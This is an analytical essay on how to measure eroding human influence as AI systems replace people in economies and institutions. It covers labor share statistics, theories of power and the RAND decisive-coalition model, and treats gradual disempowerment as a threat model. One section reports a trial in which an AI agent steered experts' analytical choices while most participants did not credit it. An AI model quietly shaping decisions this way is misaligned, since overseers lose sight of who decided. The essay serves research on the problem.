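# Indicators of eroding human influence and their precedents in social measurement

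## What would it mean to measure human influence over society?

People shape their societies by voting, choosing what to buy, taking and quitting jobs, paying taxes, serving in armies, passing on beliefs to their children, and sometimes refusing to cooperate. Human influence is the degree to which these choices, and the interests behind them, shape what economies, states and cultures do, and no statistical office publishes a figure for it.

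Much of the current interest in measuring human influence over society goes back to January 2025, when *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argued that people could lose this influence step by step as AI replaces them in society's institutions, without any sudden takeover. The hypothesis is now known by the paper's title. By October 2026, CBS News had brought it to a general audience with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026). But *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, notes that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making.

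### Why influence might depend on being needed

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fairly generous view that governments, markets and cultures broadly produce what people want. They think two mechanisms keep this true. The first is explicit control, which people exercise by voting and choosing what to buy. The second is unintended and comes from institutions' dependence on people. An economy needs workers, a state needs taxpayers and officials, and a culture needs people to make and pass on its songs and beliefs. An institution that treats these people badly enough loses the work, taxes or participation it depends on.

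This second mechanism is easy to overlook because every known society has had it. Even the regimes behind the worst episodes in history relied on people, which gave the population some influence over them, and systems that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. AI could end that reliance. If machines become a more competitive choice than people for labor, decisions, art and even companionship, institutions will no longer need people, and on this argument the explicit controls would weaken along with the implicit ones. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, which would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens have representation.

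The paper gives two reasons to doubt that people would notice their loss of influence and stop it. First, a company or government that keeps people in a role for their own sake loses ground to competitors that do not. Second, a loss of influence in one system spreads to the others. For example, companies that gain from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on shaping policy and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. At the end of the process, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

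The argument depends most on the step from "institutions need people less" to "people influence institutions less". One can accept that AI will do most of the work and still doubt this step. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians still court them. A defender of the argument would reply that these states still need everyone else, and that other people's work sustains the arrangement that gives pensioners' votes their influence. Who is right depends on whether explicit control, such as voting, can survive once institutions no longer need people, and no society has fully tested that.

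There is also some question about where one would look for the loss. Humanity, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out, has no seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. Its direction emerges from billions of people and countless institutions. Control at that scale comes down to a collective capacity to set goals and to reset them later, and it can drain away through a long series of small delegations, many of them perfectly sensible for whoever makes them. That is awkward for anyone who wants to measure it. A company that loses control of its spending has accounts in which the loss eventually shows up. Humanity keeps no such accounts, and each delegation looks harmless in the place where somebody records it. (Disempowerment can also happen inside a single conversation with a chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies that kind, and treats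 the gradual kind as more permanent and more structural.)

### The 2025 list of proposed measures

In discussing how to reduce the risk, Kulveit and colleagues list things to monitor in each of the three systems they analyse, along with effects between the systems. They leave three research questions open.

| Part of the list | What to track or find out |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labor's share of GDP; an "AI share of GDP", counted apart from labor and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make; the scale of AI spending without human supervision; how wealth divides between AI-heavy and human-centred industries |
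| Culture | The proportion of widely consumed content that comes mainly from AI; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are; changes in how culture passes from person to person |
| Politics | The complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still follow it; the role of AI in legal processes, policy-making and security forces; how well traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes |
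| Interaction effects | Whether shifts in economic power go together with shifts in political influence; whether losses in one system speed up losses in another |
| Open questions | How to tell helpful augmentation of people from harmful displacement of their influence; where the thresholds lie beyond which influence is critically weak; how to measure whether countermeasures work |

The list is a sketch, with no formulas, weights or data sources. It also acknowledges that every row is affected by the lack of an external reference point for judging how well a civilization serves its people. Nobody can compare humanity with a well-run counterpart the way a doctor compares a sick patient with healthy ones.

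*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the 2025 framework's assumption that present-day society serves people well enough for its corrective feedback loops to work. If that assumption is wrong, the essay argues, everything that follows from it needs to be reconsidered, including any governance proposals. This objection seems right about measuring levels of influence but less damaging to measuring trends. An economist can report that labor's share of income fell over twenty years without knowing whether the starting point was good.

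Still, a trend can't be interpreted as erosion without knowing which direction is worse, and the list does not always specify this. Suppose AI systems drafted more of a country's laws each year, and the laws came closer to what voters wanted. It would be unclear whether human influence had risen or fallen. The first open question, about augmentation and displacement, is another form of this problem, and most of the other rows seem hard to interpret with confidence until it is answered.

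### A thermometer and a fever

Social scientists distinguish between a *construct*, the thing they care about but cannot see, and an *indicator*, a measurement that stands in for it. When a parent takes a sick child's temperature to find out whether the child has an infection, the infection is the construct and the thermometer reading is the indicator. The indicator can change when the construct does not. A hot bath raises the reading in a healthy child, and paracetamol lowers it in a child who is still infected.

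Because single indicators mislead, a hospital may combine several. It converts temperature, pulse and breathing rate to a common scale, weights each by how much it should count, and adds them up. The result, called a *composite index*, is convenient, but the choice of weights is easy to miss, and different weights can put a different child at the top of the list.

Now suppose a company offers the hospital a new infection sensor. The hospital should check two things before buying it. The first is whether the sensor measures something the thermometer doesn't. If the two sets of readings rise and fall exactly together, the sensor adds no information. A measure has *discriminant validity* when there is evidence that it captures something different from what existing measures capture. But a different measure isn't always useful. The child's shoe size also differs from its temperature, for example.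 The second check is therefore whether doctors who already know the temperature make better predictions once they see the sensor's readings. If they do, the sensor has *incremental validity*. A new index of human influence needs the same two checks against existing statistics on income, democracy and government.

Power has long had this status of something inferred from signs. Domhoff, in *Basics of Studying Power*, treats it as an underlying trait of a group which shows itself only through indicators, and only with some probability. The reasoning runs in if-then form: if a group is powerful, then certain signs of it should turn up. Domhoff describes four that researchers have used:

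- who benefits, meaning who has most of what a society values, such as income or long life;
- who governs, meaning who sits in the important posts;
- who wins when groups fight over an issue;
- who has a reputation for power among well-informed observers.

Each of the four indicators has its own flaw. People may benefit through luck or concessions from above, people in high posts sometimes have only formal authority, parts of a decision stay hidden, and a reputation may owe a good deal to newspaper publicity. Domhoff uses indicators of very different types so that the irrelevant part of each cancels out. If all four point to the same group, there is strong evidence that it holds power.

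Combining several measures cancels out their errors only if those errors have different causes. Several of the measures proposed in the 2025 list (AI-made content, AI decisions in companies, AI in courts and ministries) would rise together whenever AI became cheaper or better, whatever happened to people's influence. Agreement among them would therefore be weak evidence that human influence was eroding.

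### Three accounts of power

Choosing better indicators requires a clearer idea of influence itself, which political scientists have debated for seventy years. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". By this definition, a man on a street corner who orders motorists to drive on the right has no power over them, because they already do so. A policeman who diverts traffic at a junction where most cars would have gone straight has some power over the drivers.

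Dahl turned the idea into a subtraction. Let p₁ be the probability that B does a certain thing if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does not. The amount of A's power over B, for that one act and that one response, is

M = p₁ − p₂

If the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes after the president appeals for it on television, and a 0.1 chance without the appeal, then M is 0.3. When the two probabilities are equal, A has no power, even if the outcome favors A.

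If A is the public and B is the state, M is a rough definition of popular influence: the chance that a government adopts a policy when people press for it, minus the chance that it does so when they do not. Influence in this sense is separate from welfare. People might be content but have no influence if their government gave them everything they wanted and would have done so whatever they said. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for a similar future, in which people stay numerous and materially prosperous but permanently lose any real say in where civilization goes.

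Dahl also distinguished the base, means and scope of power. The *base* is the stock of resources A can draw on, such as money, votes or the right to veto a bill. The *means* are the ways A uses them, and the *scope* is the set of responses A can bring about. A base has no effect until somebody uses it, so comparing bases is informative about power only so far as it supports an inference about responses. Labor's share of income is a base. The last political proposal in the table, on whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes, comes closest to covering responses, but it is also probably among the hardest to measure.

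Dahl was pessimistic about measuring power with a single number. He compared a professor who can almost always get ten students to an exam on a Friday afternoon with the New Haven police, who can stop about half the drivers near the professor's office from overstaying the parking limit. Dahl thought it was impossible to say who has more power, because there is no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into a single scale.

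Dahl later studied decisions in New Haven on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations for *Who Governs?* (1961), looking at who got proposals adopted or blocked. Different people prevailed in different fields, so no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that this method covers only issues that come up for decision and misses the power to keep an issue off the agenda. In 1974 the sociologist Steven Lukes added that the powerful may also shape what other people want, so that no grievance forms.

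In *Power* (second edition, 2005), Lukes relies on Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring Indiana steel cities with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not act until 1962. East Chicago had several steel firms, whereas Gary was a one-company town that US Steel had built and that depended on the company for its prosperity. For years nobody in Gary raised the issue, because people anticipated how the company would react. When activists did raise it, company executives agreed that pollution was terrible but neither supported nor opposed action. One activist later said that an open fight might have achieved something.

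A researcher who counted decisions in Gary before the city took up clean air would have found no proposals, no votes and no victories for US Steel. The researcher would have concluded that the company had no power over the issue, when its power was in fact greatest. Crenson thought that local institutions also affected what residents chose to care about. That influence would leave even fewer traces, because residents who don't care about an issue make no complaints that anyone could suppress. Comparing Gary with East Chicago revealed Gary's inaction, and interviews with political leaders in 51 cities supported the comparison. Clean air tended to make less progress as an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

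The case is good evidence of agenda control but weaker evidence that Gary's residents went against their own interests. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, observes that Lukes repeatedly and tacitly assumes that cleaner air would not have cost jobs, which is the point at issue. Steelworkers may have known about the smoke and judged the wages worth it. The comparison with East Chicago does not fully rule this out, since people in a town with several employers presumably had less to fear from any one of them.

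Baldwin also disputes the usual story that Bachrach, Baratz and Lukes discovered kinds of power that Dahl had missed. Dahl's 1957 definition already covers them, as Lukes has conceded, because whoever keeps an issue off the agenda, or changes what others want, gets people to do something they would not otherwise have done. On this reading, the critics disagreed with Dahl about how to measure power, and they attacked only one of the six operational measures he used in New Haven. The correction seems fair, and anyone building indicators can still use the three accounts as reasons to look for power in decisions, agendas and preferences.

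When an AI system drafts three options and a minister picks one, the record shows a human decision. It doesn't show which options never reached the minister or what shaped the minister's preference among the three. An indicator based on who signs decisions would miss both.

One part of the older theory does not fit gradual disempowerment well, however. Dahl treats power as a relation among people, and Lukes reserves the word for cases in which somebody could have acted differently, calling the rest structural determination. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, needs no coordinated seizure of power, and competition may leave each participant little room to act otherwise. People could lose influence without anybody in particular gaining it, and indexes of which group holds the most power might then show nothing unusual. Dahl's subtraction is more useful here because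 it can test whether outcomes still change when people want something else.

### Use, dependence and loss of influence

Many monitoring proposals treat three developments as one, although each requires different evidence: AI systems take over human roles, AI systems become indispensable, and human influence declines. The website *Tracking AI Influence*, for example, describes a world in which all three happen, and collects metrics for AI's influence over important social functions without distinguishing between them.

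*Use* means that people or institutions employ AI for a task. Researchers can count it from surveys and company records. A civil servant who has a chatbot summarise a report they could easily have read themselves is using AI but hardly depends on it.

*Dependence* means that the task would fail or suffer badly without the AI. Usage figures cannot establish this, because they look the same whether or not a workable alternative exists. Better evidence comes from outages, or from asking whether any staff could still do the work by hand.

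*Loss of influence* means that people's choices and interests make less difference to the outcome. People can depend on a system without losing influence to it. Hospitals depend completely on electricity, but grid operators have no say in whom they treat. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sketches a path from gradual delegation to disempowerment, but adds that dependence need not produce disempowerment. People can also lose influence without using AI themselves. For example, citizens who never touch an AI system could lose influence over a government that has used AI to replace its clerks and police.

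"Dependence" can mean that people depend on AI or that institutions depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on the second kind, but most of the easily available statistics measure the first. The two need not change together. If every worker in a country came to rely on an AI assistant, employers might still need their workers as much as before. So if we learned that half of all employees cannot do their jobs without AI, we would still know very little about whether those employees could win a strike.

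A score for current human influence does not measure whether lost influence can be recovered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0, for no meaningful human agency, to 1, for strong influence, on which a low value describes a single moment. Disempowerment is permanent only if there is also no realistic way to recover. Moon and Boudreaux describe theories in which decision-making erodes past a threshold, after which the skills, institutions and political standing needed to reclaim it may no longer exist. Two countries could hand the same share of decisions to AI and get the same score, even if one had kept officials who knew how to take the work back and the other had dismissed them years before.

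## Does labor's share of income show how much influence people have over the economy?

Labor's share of income is first on the 2025 list of proposed measures. Governments already publish it, unlike most of the other measures. The labor share is the part of an economy's income paid for work. The rest goes to the owners of capital, meaning the buildings, machines, software and other property used in production. If AI systems took over people's work, the labor share would probably fall, so it seems a natural way to track how much the economy still needs people.

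### One economy, four calculations

Suppose an economy produces output worth 100 in a year. Employees receive 55, the self-employed earn 10, and the owners of capital receive 35. Of that 35, 15 covers *depreciation*, the cost of machines and buildings wearing out or becoming obsolete.

| Method | Calculation | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| Employee pay as a share of output | 55 / 100 | 55% |
| Count all self-employed income as labor | 65 / 100 | 65% |
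| Leave self-employed income out | 55 / 90 | 61% |
| Employee pay as a share of output after depreciation | 55 / 85 | 65% |

Labor's share is hard to measure for the self-employed because their income mixes pay for work with a return on property. *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2023) gives the example of an Uber driver, whose takings pay partly for the driver's time and partly for the use of the car. The tax authorities see only the total. Karabarbounis prefers to leave this income out of the calculation, which amounts to assuming that it divides between labor and capital in the same proportion as everyone else's. US government statisticians instead assume that the self-employed earn the same hourly wage as employees. Their official series covers only nonfarm businesses, which account for about three-quarters of GDP.

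Depreciation matters more as economies invest in AI. Computers and software lose their value faster than buildings do, so shifting investment towards them increases depreciation, which by itself lowers labor's share of total output. Karabarbounis still favors the figure before depreciation for studying production, partly because statisticians have to estimate depreciation and often get it wrong. There is a case for using the figure after depreciation to study what resources people can command, since money used to replace a worn-out server isn't available for anything else.

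None of these methods distinguishes between kinds of employees. US employee pay includes bonuses and some stock options, so a chief executive's bonus raises the labor share just as a cleaner's wages do.

### The long decline and its disputed causes

For much of the twentieth century, economists thought the labor share hardly moved. In 1939, Keynes noted its stability in Britain and the United States and called it "a bit of a miracle". Nicholas Kaldor made this stability one of the standard facts about economic growth in 1957. In 1958, Robert Solow suspected that it might be an optical illusion.

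Later data favor Solow. Karabarbounis estimates that the US labor share fell by about 7 percentage points between the end of the Second World War and 2022. The global share fell by about 6 points between 1980 and 2019, in data covering countries with roughly half of world output. Among the 16 largest economies, the share rose only in Brazil, Russia and the United Kingdom. In the US, it fell within 16 of 20 industries, and almost none of the overall decline came from a shift toward industries with lower labor shares. For earlier decades, the direction of change can depend on how the self-employed are treated. Between 1929 and 1945, the US share rose by 3.0 points per decade under one method and fell by 3.9 under the other.

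Why it fell matters a great deal for anyone who wants to infer influence from it. In simplified form, Karabarbounis's model of a firm gives

labor share = (1 − c) / (μ × θ)

where *c* is the weight of capital in production, *μ* is the ratio of the firm's price to its cost of making one more unit, and *θ* is the ratio of what an extra worker earns for the firm to what the firm pays that worker. With c at 0.3 and both ratios at 1, workers receive 70% of income. Automation that raises c to 0.36 reduces their share to 64%. But a firm that gains enough market power to charge 10% above cost also brings the share down to about 64%, and so does an employer who can hold wages down to a similar degree.

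In this example, only automation makes production less dependent on people. In the other two cases, workers have lost income, and those whose employer holds down wages have also lost bargaining power, but the firm needs them as much as before. Losing 1% of their work would still reduce its output by the same amount. The labor share alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

Karabarbounis thinks the most plausible causes of the decline in labor's share are technological, including automation and cheaper capital goods, but adds that this is not necessarily the dominant view. The theory that cheaper machines lowered the share holds only if firms can substitute machines for people fairly easily. The *elasticity of substitution* must exceed 1, meaning that a 1% fall in the cost of machines relative to wages leads firms to use over 1% more machines per worker. Most older studies estimate an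 elasticity below 1, while some newer ones estimate it above 1. Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman had earlier attributed about half of the decline to higher price markups and half to cheaper capital goods.

### The record low of 2026 and AI's part in it

The US labor share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest level since the official series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. In December, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported a lower figure, 49.6%, from Commerce Department data, and said 2026 was on track to be the only year since 1929 in which less than half of US income went to workers.

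The two figures are calculated differently, so the gap between them does not mean that workers lost three points of income in three months. The Commerce Department's figure divides employees' pay and benefits by the income of the whole economy, as in the first row of the table, and so counts none of the self-employed's income as pay for work. Small quarterly movements also deserve caution, because the official share can be revised. Hiring Lab reported it as 54.1% for the first quarter, but *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that by August the figure was 53.7%.

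In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken argues that the official calculation of labor's share is distorted by taxes on production, including tariffs, because it counts them in the total that it divides by. Suppose businesses pay workers 55 out of sales of 100, and new tariffs push the value of sales up to 102. The labor share drops from 55% to 54% although owners have gained nothing. After removing these taxes, Prakken finds no decline between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. This seems the right correction for a year of surging customs duties, but his data stop just before the sharp fall in the second quarter.

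Other economists accept that labor's share has fallen but see little new in the decline. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the share had dropped 1.6 points below its pre-pandemic level (*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, Liberty Street Economics, 2026). The drop followed the pattern of earlier recessions and recoveries, and again came from declines within industries. Gregory Daco, an EY-Parthenon economist interviewed in Roytburg's *'I don't think there's a floor'* (2026), attributes the productivity gains behind the latest low to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending, most of it before the AI boom.

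Two studies have tried to isolate AI's effect on the labor share. In one, *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025) compared regions by their AI patents, using data from 2000 onwards. They estimate that AI reduced the labor share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points, from an average of 52%. The effect is small and mostly reflects technology older than today's chatbots and agents. Patents also show where people invent AI, which may not be where companies use it to replace workers.

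In *AI, Output, and Employment*, Johnston and Makridis (2026) compared industries within US states by how much of their work AI could affect. In an article about the research, they report that industries with exposure one standard deviation higher had about 10% more output by 2024, but their total wages had risen by only 4.8%. (The working paper's abstract gives the output effect as 7%.) If wages were initially 60% of output, workers received about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output. The article reports that the labor share fell by five percentage points, but its numbers imply a fall from 60% to about 57%, so the fall was probably 5% of the initial share.

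Neither result shows how much of the recent national decline AI caused. The American comparison, for instance, measures only how much more AI affected some industries than others, so it misses any effect common to all of them. It would therefore be premature to treat the 2026 record as a measure of AI's effect. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, lasting effects would probably take years to appear in data on employment and output.

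### What happens if machines can do every task

People who worry about gradual disempowerment fear a much larger fall in labor's share. A chart in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues draws on a 2024 model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* explains and questions that model.

The model orders the tasks that people do by complexity, and automation proceeds from the simplest upward. The outcome depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. If there is always a more complex task that only people can do, workers move on to it, their work stays scarce and wages hold up. If there is a maximum, which is plausible given that the brain has finite computing power, automation reaches it in finite time. Machines can then do everything that workers can, so employers have no reason to pay a worker more than a machine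 costs. Labor's share of income collapses, and nearly all income goes to the machines' owners.

The history of work partly supports the optimistic version, since trades such as "scribe" have split into hundreds of narrower ones that nobody could have listed in advance. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Nottingham quotes, reply that new jobs mostly recombine old mental operations. Someone who writes prompts for an AI system, for example, decides what they want, types a request, reads the answer and judges whether to try again. An AI system that could perform all the basic operations could presumably do a new job as soon as someone invented it. Nottingham also cites Trammell's point that, even if complexity has no limit, high wages for the remaining tasks are themselves a reason to automate them.

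*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models how labor's share of income depends on new tasks. In its simulations, the share dips as AI spreads, then settles at about 60% if enough new work for people appears, or about 40% if none does.

Korinek and Suh also consider reserving some jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, even when machines could do them. Enough of these "nostalgic" jobs would keep wages growing, though the economy would produce less. The labor share would then stay high because people had enough political influence to keep it high, so a high share would not be evidence that the economy depended on people.

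The model also suggests that the labor share might give poor warning. An economy with an endless supply of human tasks and one about to run out of them could have similar labor shares for years. The difference would show up only when automation reached the last few tasks, and by then it might be too late to do much about it.

### Could statisticians measure an "AI share of GDP"?

Kulveit and colleagues propose a more direct statistic that counts AI's output separately from labor and capital. National accounts have no obvious place for it, because they record income by who receives it and an AI system receives none. The income it generates goes to the companies that own or use it, and from there to their shareholders, workers and tax authorities.

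A hypothetical law firm bills its clients $10 million a year. It pays its paralegals $2 million and its other staff $5 million, and keeps $3 million as profit. It then replaces the paralegals with an AI service that does their work for $0.5 million. National accountants deduct that fee from the law firm's output as a purchased service and count it as the AI company's output. The law firm now contributes $9.5 million to GDP, made up of $5 million in pay and $4.5 million in profit. Its labor share has dropped from 70% to 53%.

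AI's contribution to the law firm's work could be valued at $0.5 million, the price of the service, or at $2 million, the cost of the work it replaced. By the second measure, three-quarters of that contribution is counted in the firm's profits, where it isn't identified as coming from AI. If competitors forced the firm to pass its savings on to clients, that part would disappear from the accounts and clients would get smaller bills.

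If the firm had bought a program to use for several years, the purchase would count as investment in software. If it had bought the service from a foreign company, the payment would be an import and the service would add nothing directly to the country's GDP. Roytburg explains that imported hardware also adds nothing on net, because a foreign-made AI server is counted in US investment and then subtracted as an import. US net imports of large computers rose from about $50 billion a year through 2023 to an annual rate of $450 billion in 2026, so a large amount of AI spending can add almost nothing directly to GDP.

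A separate account would therefore need a definition of which software counts as AI, and reports from companies on what they use it for. It would also need a rule for dividing the credit when a person and an AI system do a job together. The rapid fall in AI prices would cause another problem. If companies used four times as much AI at a tenth of the price, their spending on it would fall by 60% even as they relied on it more.

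No statistical office appears to publish AI's share of GDP. The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for national accounts, treats AI as a type of software and provides for showing it separately. Separate figures would help track investment in AI but would not measure what AI produces. Economists who need an AI share for their models have to choose one. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), for instance, sets AI's share of income at 20.6% and labor's at 53% in its baseline.

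Even a perfect figure would mostly measure use, which can grow without any loss of influence.

### A smaller share of a larger income

Workers can receive a smaller share of income and still be better off. In the baseline of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, an expansion of AI raises real wages but lowers labor's share, because output grows faster than pay. Makridis and Johnston found something similar in American industries, where employment rose by 3.9% for each standard deviation of exposure to AI. People whose real pay doubles can save more, leave a bad job more easily and hold out longer in a dispute, even if owners of capital gain more.

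A falling labor share is most worrying where people compete with owners of capital for something scarce. How much bread a household can buy depends on its own income and the price of bread, but whether it can buy a house in a crowded city also depends on what other people can bid. Political influence often works like the house, because advertising time before an election and the services of good lobbyists are scarce too.

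The labor share is also an unreliable guide to bargaining power. The two have sometimes moved together. Karabarbounis notes that the US share rose on some measures when the New Deal strengthened workers' bargaining position in the 1930s, and that the German share fell faster after labor reforms weakened it in the 2000s. But the labor share has also fallen in Austria, Belgium and Scandinavia, where the proportion of employees with the right to bargain collectively has stayed high and fairly stable. Some recent studies of individual workplaces find that employers' power over wages has been declining. If they are right, workers' share of income has fallen while their bargaining power has increased in at least one respect.

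Labor's share of income may be a poor guide to the power of strikes, which depends on the damage done when people stop working. At a hypothetical port where machines do everything except the final safety check, the twenty inspectors who perform it might earn a thousandth of the port's income, yet they could close it in a morning. If AI took over the safety check as well, the labor share would barely change, but the inspectors would lose their leverage. To track this kind of influence, it would help to know how much output would stop if a group of workers walked out, and how quickly the employer could replace them.

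People also influence the economy by deciding what to buy. The labor share is more informative about this kind of influence, since most households live mainly on what they earn. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) argues that rapid automation could weaken demand by moving income from workers, who spend much of it, to owners of capital, who spend little. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the top fifth of US households by income spend about 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, compared with 7.5 cents for everyone else.

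Owners can invest the income they don't spend on consumption, and investors then decide what gets built. Consumers keep some influence over investors as long as investments have to pay off through sales to households. That influence would weaken if AI companies came to sell mostly to one another or to governments. Household spending as a share of output, broken down by income group, would measure consumers' influence more closely than labor's share of income does, and much of the data already exists.

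### Would owning the machines protect people?

The best reason to doubt that a falling labor share means lost influence is that people can own capital. Karabarbounis points out that workers and capitalists are not separate groups, since workers also receive dividends and interest, and many own their homes. In a country where machines did all the work and every adult owned an equal part of them, the labor share would be zero, but households would still decide what to buy and could vote at shareholders' meetings. The labor share would also be zero if one family owned all the machines.

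Anyone who wants to use the labor share as an indicator of influence also needs figures on who owns capital, including separate statistics for owners who live abroad. In the United States, the rewards of growth have increasingly gone to profits and to high-income households that own stocks, according to James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING quoted by S&P Global (2026). AI could strengthen or reverse this trend. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) describes a November speech in which Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, contrasted a future in which competition makes AI cheap and widely available with one in which the gains go to the owners of a few winning companies. Barr thought it was still uncertain how widely people would share the benefits.

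Even if ownership became equal, someone persuaded by Kulveit and colleagues could still doubt that it would protect people for long. Shares are valuable because courts and police enforce the rights that come with them. Owners who do no work and pay no tax on wages would contribute little that the state depends on, so their property might be no safer than their votes. Owning a company also doesn't mean controlling it. A person with a pension in an index fund owns a tiny part of thousands of companies but has practically no say in any of them, and would have even less if the companies' managers handed decisions to AI systems. Competition might also slowly favor companies that reinvest everything over those that pay dividends for people to live on.

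I think history supports both sides. Landowners in many countries lived on rents for centuries without doing much of the work, which suggests that people can keep their property without being economically useful. But landowners as a class often also ran the courts and commanded the armies. Citizens with equal shares in a national AI fund would have the income but not necessarily that control.

Dahl's subtraction, applied to companies and their small shareholders, offers a way to check for it.

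## Can decisions handed to AI be counted?

Figures on income and ownership don't show who makes decisions. Kulveit and colleagues propose a more direct measure, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Calculating this fraction requires counting decisions, but there is no standard definition of a single decision.

### What counts as one decision?

Suppose an AI system sets the prices of 30,000 products at a supermarket chain every night, and one day the directors vote to expand into another country. If each price counts as a decision, AI made 30,000 of the chain's 30,001 decisions that day. If pricing as a whole counts as one decision, AI made one of two. If we count only decisions that reach the directors, AI made none.

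Published figures already have this problem. The Chinese technology news outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, analysed over a billion decisions its AI agents made in August 2026. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on its own. Most of those decisions were presumably small steps, such as opening a file or running a test.

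It might help to weight the decisions by the money at stake, the number of people they affect, or how hard they are to reverse. The supermarket's prices add up to a lot of money, but the chain can change them the next night. Closing fifty foreign stores is much harder to reverse. For gradual disempowerment, reversibility probably matters most, because the worry is about influence that people can't get back.

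AI also changes how many decisions there are. One guess, in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. A reader commented on the blog that the fraction of work done by AI doesn't account for changes in what work a company does. The same could happen with decisions. If the supermarket used to change its prices once a month and now uses AI to change them every night, AI's share of decisions rises even if people still make all the decisions they made before.

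Researchers could fix a list of decisions in advance so that many trivial new ones would not affect the result, much as statisticians price a fixed basket of goods to measure inflation. The list might include dismissals, refused loans, company mergers and prison releases. Researchers could then track who makes each kind of decision from year to year. The list would go out of date, as baskets of goods do.

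### When advice becomes the decision

Even with a fixed list, someone has to work out who made each decision, and a signature is poor evidence of that. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and offers advice, while the expert makes the decisions that matter. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 professionals who specialise in estimating cause and effect from data.

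The participants advised an invented farming co-operative on whether to extend an advisory service to all its farms or shut it down. Each analysed the co-operative's data with the help of an AI agent. The analysis involved four choices, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the participants didn't know it had been picked at random.

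Participants chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time. If the agent had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. The result can be expressed as a difference between two probabilities, which is how Dahl defined power. Participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the alternative.

The agent also favored one of the two final recommendations, again chosen at random. This had a smaller effect, of 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the earlier analytical choices alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. So the agent seems to have influenced the recommendation mostly through technical choices that a board reading the final report might never think to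 question.

The participants' accounts often left out the agent's role. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A company that recorded who signed each recommendation would have counted 50 human decisions.

There are reasons not to read too much into the 86%. Both options were defensible, so people gave up little by going along with the agent, and they might resist more when they think it is wrong. The agent also improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 55% of the analyses that people did without AI, compared with 6% of those done with it, and median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An employer who saw only those figures would want to use AI more, which is roughly how Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence.

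### The RAND model: who could settle the matter?

In an April 2026 report for RAND, Moon and Boudreaux ask which groups can settle a decision. Their model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn members' preferences into a single choice. A *decisive coalition* is a group whose agreement is enough to determine the outcome. It is *minimal* if losing any member would stop it from being decisive.

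The model has three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition (how many members are people and how many are AI systems).

For example, in a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle a vote. There are ten ways to pick three members out of five, so the committee has ten minimal decisive coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace members.

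| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When an AI replaces one member of a five-person committee that decides by majority vote, people lose a fifth of their votes but more than half of the possible all-human majorities. After a second replacement, people can decide without AI support only if all three remaining human members agree. After a third, people need at least one AI member's vote to decide anything, while the AI members can decide everything on their own. The share of human votes falls by the same amount each time, so it doesn't show that the third replacement matters more than the others.

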